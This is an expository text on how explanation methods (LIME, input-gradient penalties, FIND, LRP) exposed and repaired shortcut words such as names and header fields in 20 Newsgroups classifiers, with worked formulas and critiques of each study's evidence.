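
To find out how the classifier would do without the shortcut, Ribeiro and colleagues looked outside Usenet and downloaded pages from atheist and Christian websites, which they found through the web directory DMOZ and lists people had compiled. There are 819 pages in each class, so random guessing would be right half the time.

They trained a second SVM after removing by hand many of the words they thought would not be useful outside the dataset. The original classifier did better on one of the two test sets, and the cleaned one did better on the other.

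| Classifier | Newsgroup test posts | Religion web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

On the 717 test posts of the by-date version, these figures correspond to 43 mistakes for the original classifier and 82 for the cleaned one. On the 1,638 web pages, the cleaned classifier got about 190 more right than the original. Most people would choose by test accuracy and so pick the original classifier, which did worse on the web pages.

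The original classifier's fall from 94.0% to 57.3% cannot be attributed to its shortcuts alone, because web pages differ from newsgroup posts in other ways. They have menus and copyright notices, they address visitors rather than opponents in an argument, and many were written years after 1993. The cleaned classifier also loses almost 20 points on them. The 11.7-point gap between the two classifiers on the web pages is better evidence of the shortcuts' effect, since both were tested on the same pages and differed only in the words available in training. The removed words therefore did harm as a group, but this comparison doesn't identify which ones did, or how much of the harm came from "Posting".

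How they did harm is also uncertain. About 71% of the training posts without "Posting" are Christian. No web page has an NNTP-Posting-Host line, so the original classifier may have leaned towards Christianity on every page. If it had been right on 95% of the Christian pages and only 20% of the atheist ones, its overall accuracy would have been 57.5%, almost exactly the reported figure. Such a classifier might have learned plenty of religious vocabulary and need only a different threshold, whereas one that was right on 57% of both kinds of page would have learned very little about religion. Ribeiro and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, which is consistent with both possibilities.

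The naive Bayes result in the previous section somewhat supports the threshold explanation, because that classifier learned the topic despite the shortcuts. But it was a different kind of classifier, and its test posts came from the same newsgroups as its training posts.

The web pages may have artefacts of their own. Neither classifier trained on them, so neither could have learned to exploit a web designer's name or a site's menu. But pages from the same site resemble one another, and if one large site supplied many of the 819 atheist pages, a single misleading phrase in its menu could move the result by several points. The paper doesn't give the number of sites. The web pages may also share text with the newsgroup posts. In a post from the religion pair on Hugging Face, Maddi Hausmann tells another user to reread the group's FAQs, especially "Constructing a Logical Argument". Atheist websites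 could well have copies of documents like that, so some of the pages may contain text that the newsgroup's members knew and quoted.

### Crowd workers choose a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues next tested whether explanations would help people choose the classifier that did better on the web pages. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they recruited workers who had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw the posts and both classifiers' explanations side by side, then decided which classifier would perform better in the real world. Workers saw at most six posts, with at most six words per explanation. The researchers randomized which classifier was on the left and the order of the posts.

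The experiment had four conditions, with 100 workers in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler greedy method, which repeatedly deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted class until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by what Ribeiro and colleagues call submodular pick.

Submodular pick tries to show a person as many important words as possible in a few explanations. It starts by explaining every post and calculates an importance for each word j:

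Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the relevance score of word j in the explanation of post i. If "Posting" has a score of 0.16 in nine explanations, its importance is √1.44 = 1.2. If "Keith" has the same score in only one, its importance is √0.16 = 0.4. The algorithm then chooses posts one at a time, each time taking the post whose explanation adds the most importance in words the reader has not yet seen. After a post with "Posting" and "Host", another post with the same two words adds nothing, so a post with "God" and "Jesus" would come next. This method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. For this experiment, the researchers changed the algorithm slightly so that it alternated between the two classifiers.

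In all four conditions, the workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier as the better one. They did much better with submodular pick than with random posts, and better with LIME than with the greedy method whichever way the posts were chosen. With 100 workers per condition, the standard error of each percentage is at most five points, so small differences could be due to chance.

Submodular pick plausibly helps expose this shortcut. About half of the atheist posts contain "Posting", and almost none of the Christian ones do, so a random selection of six posts could include only one or two in which the word matters. Submodular pick would almost certainly include it because the algorithm favours words that matter in many posts. For the same reason, it could easily miss a name that matters in only a handful of posts.

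### What the workers' choices can prove

No workers in the experiment saw the posts and predictions without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues compare the workers' choices with those of someone who looks only at test accuracy, who would always choose wrongly. This comparison is a fair picture of common practice, but it does not show how much the explanations added to what the workers could have inferred by themselves.

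Another experiment in the same paper shows why this matters. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. After seeing the explanations, 25 students mentioned snow as a possible clue, up from 12, and three trusted the classifier, down from ten. The explanations clearly helped, but almost half of the students had thought of the snow without them. Mechanical Turk workers would probably have found it harder to guess anything from newsgroup posts alone, particularly since the original classifier was right more often, but this can't be confirmed without a comparison group.

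Every worker chose between the same two classifiers. One hundred people per condition is enough to estimate how people judge this pair, but not how they would judge others. The pair also favoured the method. The researchers had made the cleaned classifier by removing words that looked irrelevant to religion, and the workers then preferred the classifier whose explanations contained fewer such words, so both groups applied the same idea of what a sensible word is. Results on the web pages independently confirm that this idea led to the right choice in this case. A harder test would have included a classifier with sensible-looking words that failed on the web pages, or one with odd-looking words that did well there.

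The shortcut was also one that LIME is able to show. LIME's explanations for text consist of words that are present or absent, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this can't capture everything. Their example is a classifier that calls sepia photographs "retro", which no highlighted patch of the picture could explain. A text classifier could similarly rely on the length of a post or the order of its words. LIME would still produce a list of words, and nothing in the list need point to the real cause. "Posting" was about as easy as a shortcut can be, since it was a single word, had a large effect and looked out of place to anyone who read it. (In a further experiment, workers removed such words themselves and improved the original classifier.)

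### A shortcut that looked like content

A later test of LIME, by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, included a shortcut that did not look out of place. The paper examined how much LIME's random sampling affects its results. LIME generates different altered copies of a post each time it runs, so the words in its explanation may differ too. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to this.

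Zhang and colleagues began with artificial data, for which they knew which features mattered. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region three of eight features determined the class. They trained a random forest on the data, chose one point in each region and ran LIME 100 times on each point. LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions, and in some regions it missed the ones that mattered locally. When they retested one of these points with samples ten times closer to it, LIME found the right features. As in the small example with "Posting" and "Host", the explanation depended on how far LIME's samples were from the original input.

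Zhang and colleagues then trained multinomial naive Bayes classifiers on two pairs of newsgroups and again ran LIME 100 times on each post they examined. The classifier for the religion pair had a test accuracy of 90.7%, but LIME could select different words in different runs, and many of the words it selected often were uninformative. Words with similar effects probably replaced one another depending on the sample. Zhang and colleagues could have checked the selected words against the classifier's own word weights, which can be read without LIME, but they don't report doing so.

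The other pair was sci.electronics and sci.crypt, with a test accuracy of 92.1%. For one post, LIME selected the same three words in all 100 runs: "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". Zhang and colleagues describe these words as "relevant in content" and write that they make the model "seem very credible". They found the words for another post uninformative, and count such differences between posts as a kind of uncertainty in LIME. But a classifier may rely on relevant words for one post and irrelevant words for another, and a faithful explanation method should then show that difference.

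More seriously, two of the three credible words have no connection with cryptography. On 21 April 1993, David Sternlight posted a reply to sci.crypt about laws on importing encryption equipment. His signature began with his full name, and his address, strnlght@netcom.com, came from his internet provider, Netcom. Netcom's other customers included Maddi Hausmann, who signed her advice about the FAQs in the religion pair with a netcom.com address.

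Sternlight was a well-known figure in the group. Two days later, Martin Hannigan sent a message to sci.crypt and three other newsgroups, including alt.fan.david-sternlight. In it, he and another user argue about whether people should make fun of Sternlight, and the quoted text includes a mock signature that names him as "Net.Police". A message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, *Sternlight update* (1994), still refers to him as "a familiar name" in a sci.crypt discussion of key lengths. His name therefore appeared in his own posts, in replies to them and in arguments about him, much as "keith" did in alt.atheism.

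LIME can only select words that are in the post, so the post that Zhang and colleagues explained must contain both "sternlight" and "netcom". Either Sternlight wrote it, or its author mentioned or quoted him. Both words help identify sci.crypt posts from 1993 but would not help identify a magazine article about cryptography. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues list one indicative word, "information", for the post, which they otherwise call uninformative. The classifier may have learned this word from Sternlight's signature too, since it continues with a sentence about the accuracy of "our information". The paper does not show whether it did, but a search of the training posts could settle the question.

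LIME's explanation was stable, since the same words came up in all 100 runs, and it may well have been faithful, since the classifier probably did rely on them. The mistake was in interpreting the words, so none of this counts against LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues' workers could see that "Posting" had nothing to do with religion. But a reader has to know who David Sternlight was to see that "sternlight" has nothing to do with encryption, and anyone else could take the name for a cipher or a famous cryptographer. Replacing it with an invented surname, and "netcom" with another provider, would show how much the classifier's decision depended on Sternlight rather than the subject.

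## Repairing a newsgroup classifier from its explanations

Once an explanation has exposed a shortcut, the simplest repair is to delete the misleading words from the training posts and retrain the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers do this for their original SVM, which correctly classified 94.0% of newsgroup test posts but only 57.3% of the religion web pages. Other researchers penalize a neural network for relying on the wrong words, switch off some of its features, or let people edit a classifier's word list. Several of these repairs worked, but it is harder to establish whether they worked because of the explanations.

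### Deleting words over three rounds

Each crowd worker saw ten posts with ten highlighted words per post and marked the words the classifier should not use. The workers were not experts in machine learning and did not know that the web pages existed, so they could judge the words only by their meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained the SVM without the marked words and showed the new explanations to the next workers.

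| Round | Classifiers shown | Workers per classifier | New classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 250 |

Retraining between rounds matters because a classifier that loses one shortcut can come to rely on another. Without "Posting" and "Host", for example, the SVM might rely more on names such as "Keith", which workers could then mark in the next round.

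The researchers ran the experiment once with posts chosen by submodular pick and once with random posts. Over three rounds, workers removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random posts. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so a path from the original SVM to a final classifier took just under 11 minutes. If all 310 sessions in the table took 3.6 minutes each, the 250 classifiers required more than 18 hours of work in total.

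Accuracy on the religion web pages rose in both versions, and it rose more with chosen posts. Ribeiro and colleagues show the gain in a chart but do not state the final accuracy in the text. Boyd-Graber's lecture slides *Interpretability*, adapted from Ribeiro's, include a version of the chart with a vertical axis from 50% to 80%, so the average gain was presumably less than 23 points. The SVM that the researchers had cleaned by hand gained 11.7 points.

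The 250 final classifiers are not fully independent, because each of the first ten workers made deletions that 25 of the classifiers inherited. One careless worker at the start could therefore affect a tenth of the results.

A worker's path could include at most 300 different words over three rounds (ten words from each of ten posts per round). When submodular pick chose the posts, the workers therefore removed at least two thirds of the different words they saw. Submodular pick avoids repeating words, so it probably gave them more words to judge than random selection did. This alone could explain why they removed more words and ended up with better classifiers.

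The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the 200 words removed with chosen posts, at least half of the workers selected 174, and all of them selected 68. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct models. The agreement supports the claim that the models were similar, but people can also agree on a bad deletion, so the evidence that the models were correct is their improvement on the web pages.

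### Penalizing a network for using the wrong words

Deleting a word removes it from every post, including those where it is relevant. "Host" is useless as part of a header field, but in a discussion of communion it can mean the consecrated bread. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead proposed keeping the word in the data and penalizing a neural network during training for relying on it in posts where someone has marked it as irrelevant.

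The penalty uses input gradients. An input gradient measures how fast the network's output changes when one input number changes slightly. If the inputs are tf-idf values, each post has one gradient per word in the vocabulary. The network learns by making the following loss as small as possible:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n stands for a post, k for a class and d for a word. The three terms do different jobs:

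- **Right answers:** yₙₖ is 1 for the post's true class and 0 for the other, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. The term is small when the network gives the true class a high probability. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.
- **Right reasons:** Aₙ_d is 1 if somebody has marked word d as irrelevant in post n and 0 otherwise. The term squares the gradient of every marked word and ignores all the others.
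- **Small weights:** θᵢ is one of the network's own parameters. This common addition discourages extreme values.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

For a two-class additive model, the gradient in the second term is w × (1 − 2p), where w is the word's weight and p the probability of atheism. Suppose "host" has a weight of 2 in a post with p = 0.9. Its gradient is 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6, and the square is 2.56. If training cuts the weight to 0.2 and other words keep p at 0.9, the square falls to 0.0256, a hundredth of what it was. An unmarked word like "god" can keep any weight without a penalty. When p is exactly 0.5, meaning the classifier is undecided, the penalty is zero even for marked words.

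Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients for relevant words instead. They decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and small gradients can be appropriate when the network makes a prediction with very high confidence.

Choosing λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, the usual method, would favour a penalty too weak to remove the shortcuts, because held-out newsgroup posts contain the same shortcuts as the training posts. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. With a much larger λ₁, the labels have too little influence on training, and the network does no better than guessing.

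### Training a series of different networks

Often nobody has marked the irrelevant words. For this case, Ross and colleagues devised a procedure that they call find-another-explanation:

1. Train a network without any marks.
2. Find its largest input gradient and mark every gradient that is at least a fraction c as large. They often set c to 0.67.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked inputs.
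4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

If the gradients for a post were 0.9 for "posting", 0.7 for "host" and 0.5 for "keith", the cutoff would be 0.67 × 0.9 ≈ 0.60, and the procedure would mark the first two words. The next network might rely on "keith", and the one after that on "god". Because the procedure would mark "god" as readily as "host", someone who knows the subject has to examine the finished networks and choose among them.

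Ross and colleagues tried this on the religion pair, using a network with two hidden layers and 5,000 tf-idf features. The first network was 94% accurate. In later networks, the words most associated with each newsgroup changed but mostly still made sense. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

The high training accuracy suggests that the posts contain many overlapping clues and that a network can fit them in several ways. The unstable test accuracy is ambiguous, because the same shortcuts work on the test posts. A network that stopped using names and headers should do somewhat worse on those posts, as the hand-cleaned SVM did, and better elsewhere. But a network that relied instead on rare words that happened to fit the training posts would also do worse on the test posts, without doing better elsewhere. Testing on the religion web pages could have distinguished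 these cases, but Ross and colleagues report no results on them.

Their successful repairs were on constructed image and tabular data, not on newsgroups. In one dataset, they added a small grey square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade corresponded to the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test. When they penalized the network for using the squares, it reached about 96% on the test, as high as a network trained on pictures without them.

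For the other dataset, the researchers joined measurements of flowers to unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so that both predicted the class. Average test accuracy was 92%, and it fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they trained the model with a penalty for relying on those measurements, removing them made almost no difference. Find-another-explanation also reduced the reliance on both shortcuts, without any annotations from the researchers.

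In both datasets, the researchers had added the shortcut themselves, so they could mark it exactly. To do the same for the religion pair, somebody would have to find the names, addresses and header words in over a thousand posts. Marking every post may not be necessary. In a dataset of tiny artificial images, marking 50 images was enough to make a network switch from one rule to another, provided that every training batch included some of them.

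### Switching off features of a neural network

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) repaired neural networks trained on the religion pair and tested the repaired networks on the religion web pages. The people in their experiment judged features that a network had learned from the posts, instead of marking single words.

The networks were small convolutional networks with 30 features each. Every feature has a filter that looks for a certain kind of phrase, with ten filters each for runs of two, three and four words. The filter scores all runs of its length in a post, and the highest score becomes the feature's value. The last layer turns the 30 values into probabilities:

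p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of feature values, W holds one weight for each combination of feature and class, and b holds a constant for each class. The softmax function converts the scores into class probabilities. Q starts as a table of ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. To disable a feature, the researchers set its column in Q to zero, so its value no longer affects the prediction.

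For each feature, the researchers drew a word cloud of the phrases that had produced its value in the training posts, with larger type for higher values. Ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each cloud and said whether it was relevant to Christianity, atheism or neither. If the majority did not choose the class that the feature's weights favoured, the researchers disabled the feature. A cloud full of "Keith" and "Schneider" would fail this test because the names are unrelated to either belief. The researchers then retrained the last layer on the original posts and left the filters unchanged.

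They did this for three networks with different random starting points and disabled an average of 14.33 features per network, almost half.

| Test data | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroup test posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Religion web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |

On the newsgroup posts, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.0%, or about 18 more mistakes in 717 posts. On the web pages, the F1 score for atheism improved most, rising by about 0.15 from 0.567. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues noticed that many prominent words for atheism were people's names, including Keith, Gregg and Schneider. They had removed headers and footers from the posts but do not mention removing quotations, so lines introducing quotations from Keith Schneider may have remained.

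The low starting score for atheism suggests that these networks did badly on the web pages partly because they tended to predict Christianity when the features they associated with atheism were missing. They had learned to recognize atheists by names that the web pages lack, and disabling features helped most with atheism. The same may be true of the SVM, but that was a different kind of classifier, trained on posts with headers.

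The macro F1 scores may understate the improvement on the web pages. The group scores on the newsgroup test after the repair are 0.798 and 0.853, which average 0.826. The reported macro score is 0.828, so the researchers did not simply average the groups. They may have averaged precision and recall over the groups and then combined the two averages. That formula never gives a lower score than the simple average, and it raises the score most for a classifier that strongly favours one class, as the unrepaired networks probably did on the web pages.

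The religion experiment has no comparison in which the researchers disabled other features. A network with 16 features is simpler than one with 30, so it might do better on unfamiliar text even with the 14 disabled features chosen at random. An earlier experiment in the paper makes this less likely. Workers rated the features of networks trained on 500 restaurant reviews, and the researchers disabled the best, middle or worst ten. Macro F1 fell from 0.732 to 0.676 without the best features and to 0.710 without the middle ones, but rose to 0.743 without the worst. So the workers could tell useful features from useless ones, at least for reviews.

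The workers were less successful with networks that detect abusive messages. These networks tended to classify harmless text about women as abusive, and disabling the features the workers rejected made the overall gender bias worse. Many of the features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and these remained active. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gendered words, the bias on the original test data fell below its starting level, but the networks lost some accuracy. A feature in a newsgroup classifier could also combine a religious phrase with a regular poster's name, and a worker who saw the religious phrase would probably keep it.

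### Editing the words of a hockey classifier

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) included a group that worked without explanations, unlike the LIME study and the religion experiment in *FIND*. Its prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an e-mail program and sorts posts from the hockey and baseball newsgroups into two folders.

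The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier started with five messages in each folder, and another 1,185 were unlabelled. The 37 people in the control group could only put messages into the right folder, which added them to the training data. The other 40 could do this too, but they also saw explanations of the predictions and could add words, remove words or change a word's importance.

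EluciDebug uses multinomial naive Bayes, so its explanations can show the actual calculation. The probability of a word w in class c is

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages of that class, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. When people drag a word's bar upwards, they increase its p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and "goalie" occurs once. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.04. If a participant raises p for "goalie" to 11, the probability becomes (11 + 1) / (20 + 40) = 0.2. EluciDebug adjusts p as the training data grow, so that the participant's correction keeps its effect.

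| Average result | Control group | Explanations and word editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages viewed | 296 | 151 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The short list began with the ten words that best separated the two folders. The software updated the control group's list after each new label. The other group edited its list by hand and ended up with about 36 words. Kulesza and colleagues had found in a separate test that increasing the number of automatically chosen words from ten to 50 did not improve the F1 score, so the longer list alone probably doesn't explain the advantage of the group that edited by hand.

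The control group did better when the classifier could use every word. Kulesza and colleagues attribute this to its much larger number of labels, and it was never ahead after equal numbers of actions. Shortcuts may also have helped, because EluciDebug uses senders' names and 182 labelled messages contain many names of regular posters. The score of 0.94 was measured on posts from the same two newsgroups, where those names are good clues. Without an outside test like the religion web pages, the experiment cannot show which group's classifier was better at recognising hockey as a topic.

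Participants who had seen explanations also scored higher than the control group on a questionnaire about how the classifier worked (15.8 out of 24, against 10.4). But they could look at a chart of the important words while answering, and the control group could not. Most of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, which are much easier to answer with the chart.

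The comparison between the groups doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations either, because the control group saw no explanations and couldn't edit words. The participants' edits suggest that their own knowledge mattered a lot. On average, they removed 7.4 of the ten words on the original list and added 34.5 new ones. The new words weren't on the list, so participants must have thought of them or found them in the messages. Somebody who follows hockey could add "goalie" and "puck" without seeing any explanation.

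### Could people prune the words without explanations?

In an interview on the podcast Data Skeptic, Ribeiro said that he knows which words a model should use because he knows something about atheism and Christianity. In the word-removal study, the workers used such knowledge to judge words that LIME selected. A vocabulary has thousands of words, so any method that picks out a few hundred suspicious ones saves a lot of time, but it may not have to explain the classifier to do so.

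Simple counts would find many of the same words without a classifier or an explanation. "Posting", for example, would be near the top of any list of words sorted by how unevenly the two newsgroups use them. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also mention a 2011 system by Burr Settles that asks people to label selected words and adjusts the classifier accordingly, without showing them any explanations.

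An unfaithful explanation method might also improve the classifier. Suppose a program highlighted ten random words in each post and presented them as the explanation for the decision. Workers would still mark "Host", "edu" and "Keith" for deletion whenever these came up, and the retrained classifier would probably be more accurate. The gain might be smaller, because more of the highlighted words would be ones the classifier hardly uses, but deleting those would do little harm. Better accuracy on the web pages is therefore good evidence that the workers deleted the right words, but only weak evidence that LIME was faithful.

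The argument is weaker for *FIND*. Nobody can tell what a network's filter detects from a row of numbers, so people need an explanation of the filter before they can decide whether to disable it. They could instead delete the names from the posts and train a new network, but Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not test this.

A direct test would repeat the LIME study with three groups of workers. The first group would see LIME's words, the second would see the words whose counts differ most between the two newsgroups, and the third would see random words from the posts. Each group would judge the same number of words, and the researchers would test the retrained classifiers on the religion web pages. If the first two groups did equally well, the counts would be the better tool for this dataset, since they take less computation.

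## Deleting words to compare explanation methods

A word-deletion test needs only the classifier, whereas the repairs in the previous section depended on people to judge which words made sense. Researchers delete a post's words in order of their relevance scores and measure how fast accuracy changes. If a method has found the words that the classifier relies on, deleting them first should lower accuracy faster than deleting other words first.

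*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) deleted words from newsgroup posts to compare two explanation methods, sensitivity analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### Sensitivity analysis and LRP

Sensitivity analysis scores an input by how strongly the output reacts when that input changes slightly:

Rᵢ = (∂f / ∂xᵢ)²

Here f is the network's score for a class and xᵢ is one of its input numbers. Because of the square, a word that counts for the class gets the same relevance as a word that counts equally strongly against it.

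LRP, the method that marked "Kolstad" in the electronics post, divides up the score itself. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that feed it by this rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼ + bⱼ / n

- xᵢ is the value of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer.
- bⱼ is a constant that belongs to unit j. LRP splits it equally among the n units that feed j.
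- Rⱼ is the relevance that unit j has already received.

The denominator can come close to zero, which would produce enormous relevance values. Arras and colleagues therefore add 0.01 to it (or subtract 0.01 if it is negative) and spread the same amount over the numerators, so that the relevance in every layer still adds up to the classifier's score.

A tiny example network has two inputs, 4 for "orbit" and 1 for "doctor". One hidden unit multiplies them by 1 and −2 and adds the results, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. The network multiplies this by 3, so its score for sci.space is 6.

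| Word | Contribution to the hidden unit | LRP | Sensitivity analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "orbit" | 4 | 4/2 × 6 = 12 | 3² = 9 |
| "doctor" | −2 | −2/2 × 6 = −6 | (−6)² = 36 |

The LRP scores add up to 6 and show that "doctor" counts against sci.space. (With the extra 0.01, they would be 11.96 and −5.96.) Sensitivity analysis ranks "doctor" first because raising its value by 1 would lower the score by 6, while raising the value of "orbit" by 1 would add only 3. Both calculations are correct, but LRP divides the current score among the words, while sensitivity analysis measures how the score would change if a word's value changed.

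Real networks represent each word by hundreds of numbers. Arras and colleagues add up the relevance of all of a word's numbers to get one score for the word. In one post from sci.space, LRP gives "ride" a strongly negative score for groups other than rec.motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis gives it a small positive score for the same groups.

### The classifiers and the deletions

Arras and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the by-date version, after removing headers and cutting posts off at 400 words. They do not mention removing signatures or quotations, so many names probably remained. The network has 800 filters, each covering two neighbouring words, and represents each word with a ready-made word2vec vector of 300 numbers. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), a longer paper, added two more networks and a linear SVM, which is an additive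 model.

| Classifier | Words per filter | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNN1 | 1 | 79.79% |
| CNN2 (the original network) | 2 | 80.19% |
| CNN3 | 3 | 79.75% |
| Linear SVM on tf-idf values | – | 80.10% |

The SVM ignores word order and does as well as the networks, as one would expect with keyword-driven labels.

To delete a word, the researchers set all 300 of its numbers to zero and leave the gap in place. They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, deleted up to 50 words from each, and classified the posts again as they went along. They calculated the relevance scores only once, on the complete posts. The longer paper has three experiments:

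| Posts at the start | Scores explain | Deleted first | Good scores should make accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| correctly classified | the true group | highest scores | fall quickly from 100% |
| misclassified | the true group | lowest scores | rise quickly from 0% |
| misclassified | the wrongly predicted group | highest scores | rise quickly from 0% |

The last two experiments are meant to find words that misled the network. If the network assigned a sci.space post about astronauts' health to sci.med, deleting "sickness" might correct the prediction.

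Deleting any 50 words can lower a classifier's accuracy, so the researchers also deleted words at random, ten times for each post. The standard deviation of accuracy over these runs was always below 1.41 percentage points.

LRP gave the steepest curve in all three experiments and all three networks. On correctly classified posts, sensitivity analysis also beat random deletion, but by less than LRP did. Arras and colleagues show the curves only as charts, so LRP's lead is hard to state exactly. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report the same ranking for 4,154 newsgroup posts. If these are the correctly classified posts among the 4,963, only about 800 were left for the other two experiments.

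In the second experiment, sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion. Its lowest possible score is zero, which it gives to words that have no effect on the network, so deleting the lowest-scoring words first changes almost nothing. Random deletion sometimes removes a misleading word. This result was predictable from the formula, because squaring removes the sign and the method therefore cannot identify words that count against a group.

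LRP's better result is also no evidence that its layer-by-layer procedure improves on gradients. All three networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Poerner and colleagues point out that on such networks LRP gives practically the same scores as gradient times input, a method that multiplies each input by the gradient of the class score. (In the tiny network, this is 4 × 3 = 12 for "orbit" and 1 × −6 = −6 for "doctor".) The version that Arras and colleagues used differs slightly because it also distributes the constants. They therefore compared roughly gradient times input with a squared gradient, and the result supports keeping the sign and the size of the input.

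### Building document vectors from relevance scores

Arras and colleagues did not run the deletion test on the SVM, because removing a word from a bag of words is not comparable to setting a word vector to zero. To compare the SVM with the networks, they turned the relevance scores into a summary of each post:

d = Σₜ Rₜ × xₜ

Here xₜ is the vector of the word at position t, and Rₜ is that word's relevance for the group the classifier predicted. Words with high scores dominate the summary d. In a finer version, each of the 300 numbers in a word's vector has its own relevance score, rather than one score for the whole word. For the SVM, the summary is a list of the words' relevance scores.

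The researchers then gave each post in one half of the test set the most common label among its nearest neighbours (the posts with the most similar summaries) in the other half. They did this for ten random splits and report the best average accuracy across different numbers of neighbours.

| Summary built from | LRP | Sensitivity analysis | tf-idf | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
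| Word vectors, CNN2, one score per number | 80.8% | 79.9% | – | – |
| Word vectors, CNN2, one score per word | 78.5% | 77.7% | – | – |
| Word vectors, no classifier | – | – | 68.2% | 62.1% |
| Bag of words, SVM | 79.8% | 78.4% | – | – |
| Bag of words, no classifier | – | – | 75.9% | 66.7% |

Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is more explainable than the SVM. They rely on a difference of one percentage point (80.8% against 79.8%), which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. When each word gets a single score, as a reader of an explanation would see, the SVM is ahead by 1.3 points.

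LRP's large lead over tf-idf is unsurprising because its relevance scores depend on the classifier's prediction. A useless explanation method that ignored the post and put only the predicted group into the summary would score about 80% in this test, because the classifier is right about that often. Sensitivity analysis also has access to the prediction, while tf-idf does not, so comparing LRP with sensitivity analysis is fairer. LRP leads that comparison by around one point.

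The two classifiers also differ in the words they use. The SVM's top words for sci.space include "henry", "pat" and "nicho". Of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training posts, 79.1% are in sci.space, and "nicho" occurs only there, in nine posts. CNN2's top 30 for the same group are words like "spacecraft", "orbit" and "Martian", and some of the 30 never occur in the training posts. The network can still use these words because word2vec gives related words similar vectors. This may also be why it relies less on names, as the vector for "Henry" probably resembles those of many other first names.

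Arras and colleagues treat the names as a weakness of the SVM, which is reasonable if one wants a classifier of topics. But the names don't count against the explanation, because the SVM is an additive model and did use "henry".

### Why methods agree on an additive model

Suppose a classifier's score for a group is

s = b + Σᵢ wᵢ × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of word i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Several explanation methods then give word i the same relevance:

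- **Gradient times input:** The gradient of s with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, so the relevance is wᵢxᵢ.
- **Omission of one word:** Setting xᵢ to zero removes one term from the sum, and the score changes by wᵢxᵢ.
- **Shapley value:** This method, borrowed from game theory, starts with an empty text (all values zero) and adds the words one by one. A word's relevance is the average change in the score when it arrives, taken over all possible orders. Here the change is wᵢxᵢ in every order, so the average is too.

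LRP also gives wᵢxᵢ, plus an equal share of b if it distributes the constants. A post with three words and b = 0.1 shows the agreement:

| Word | Value | Weight | Gradient × input | Omission | Shapley value | Squared gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "orbit" | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4 |
| "moon" | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9 |
| "thanks" | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |

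The score is 0.1 + 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.6. "Orbit" raises the score by 1.0 whether it is added first (from 0.1 to 1.1) or last (from 0.6 to 1.6).

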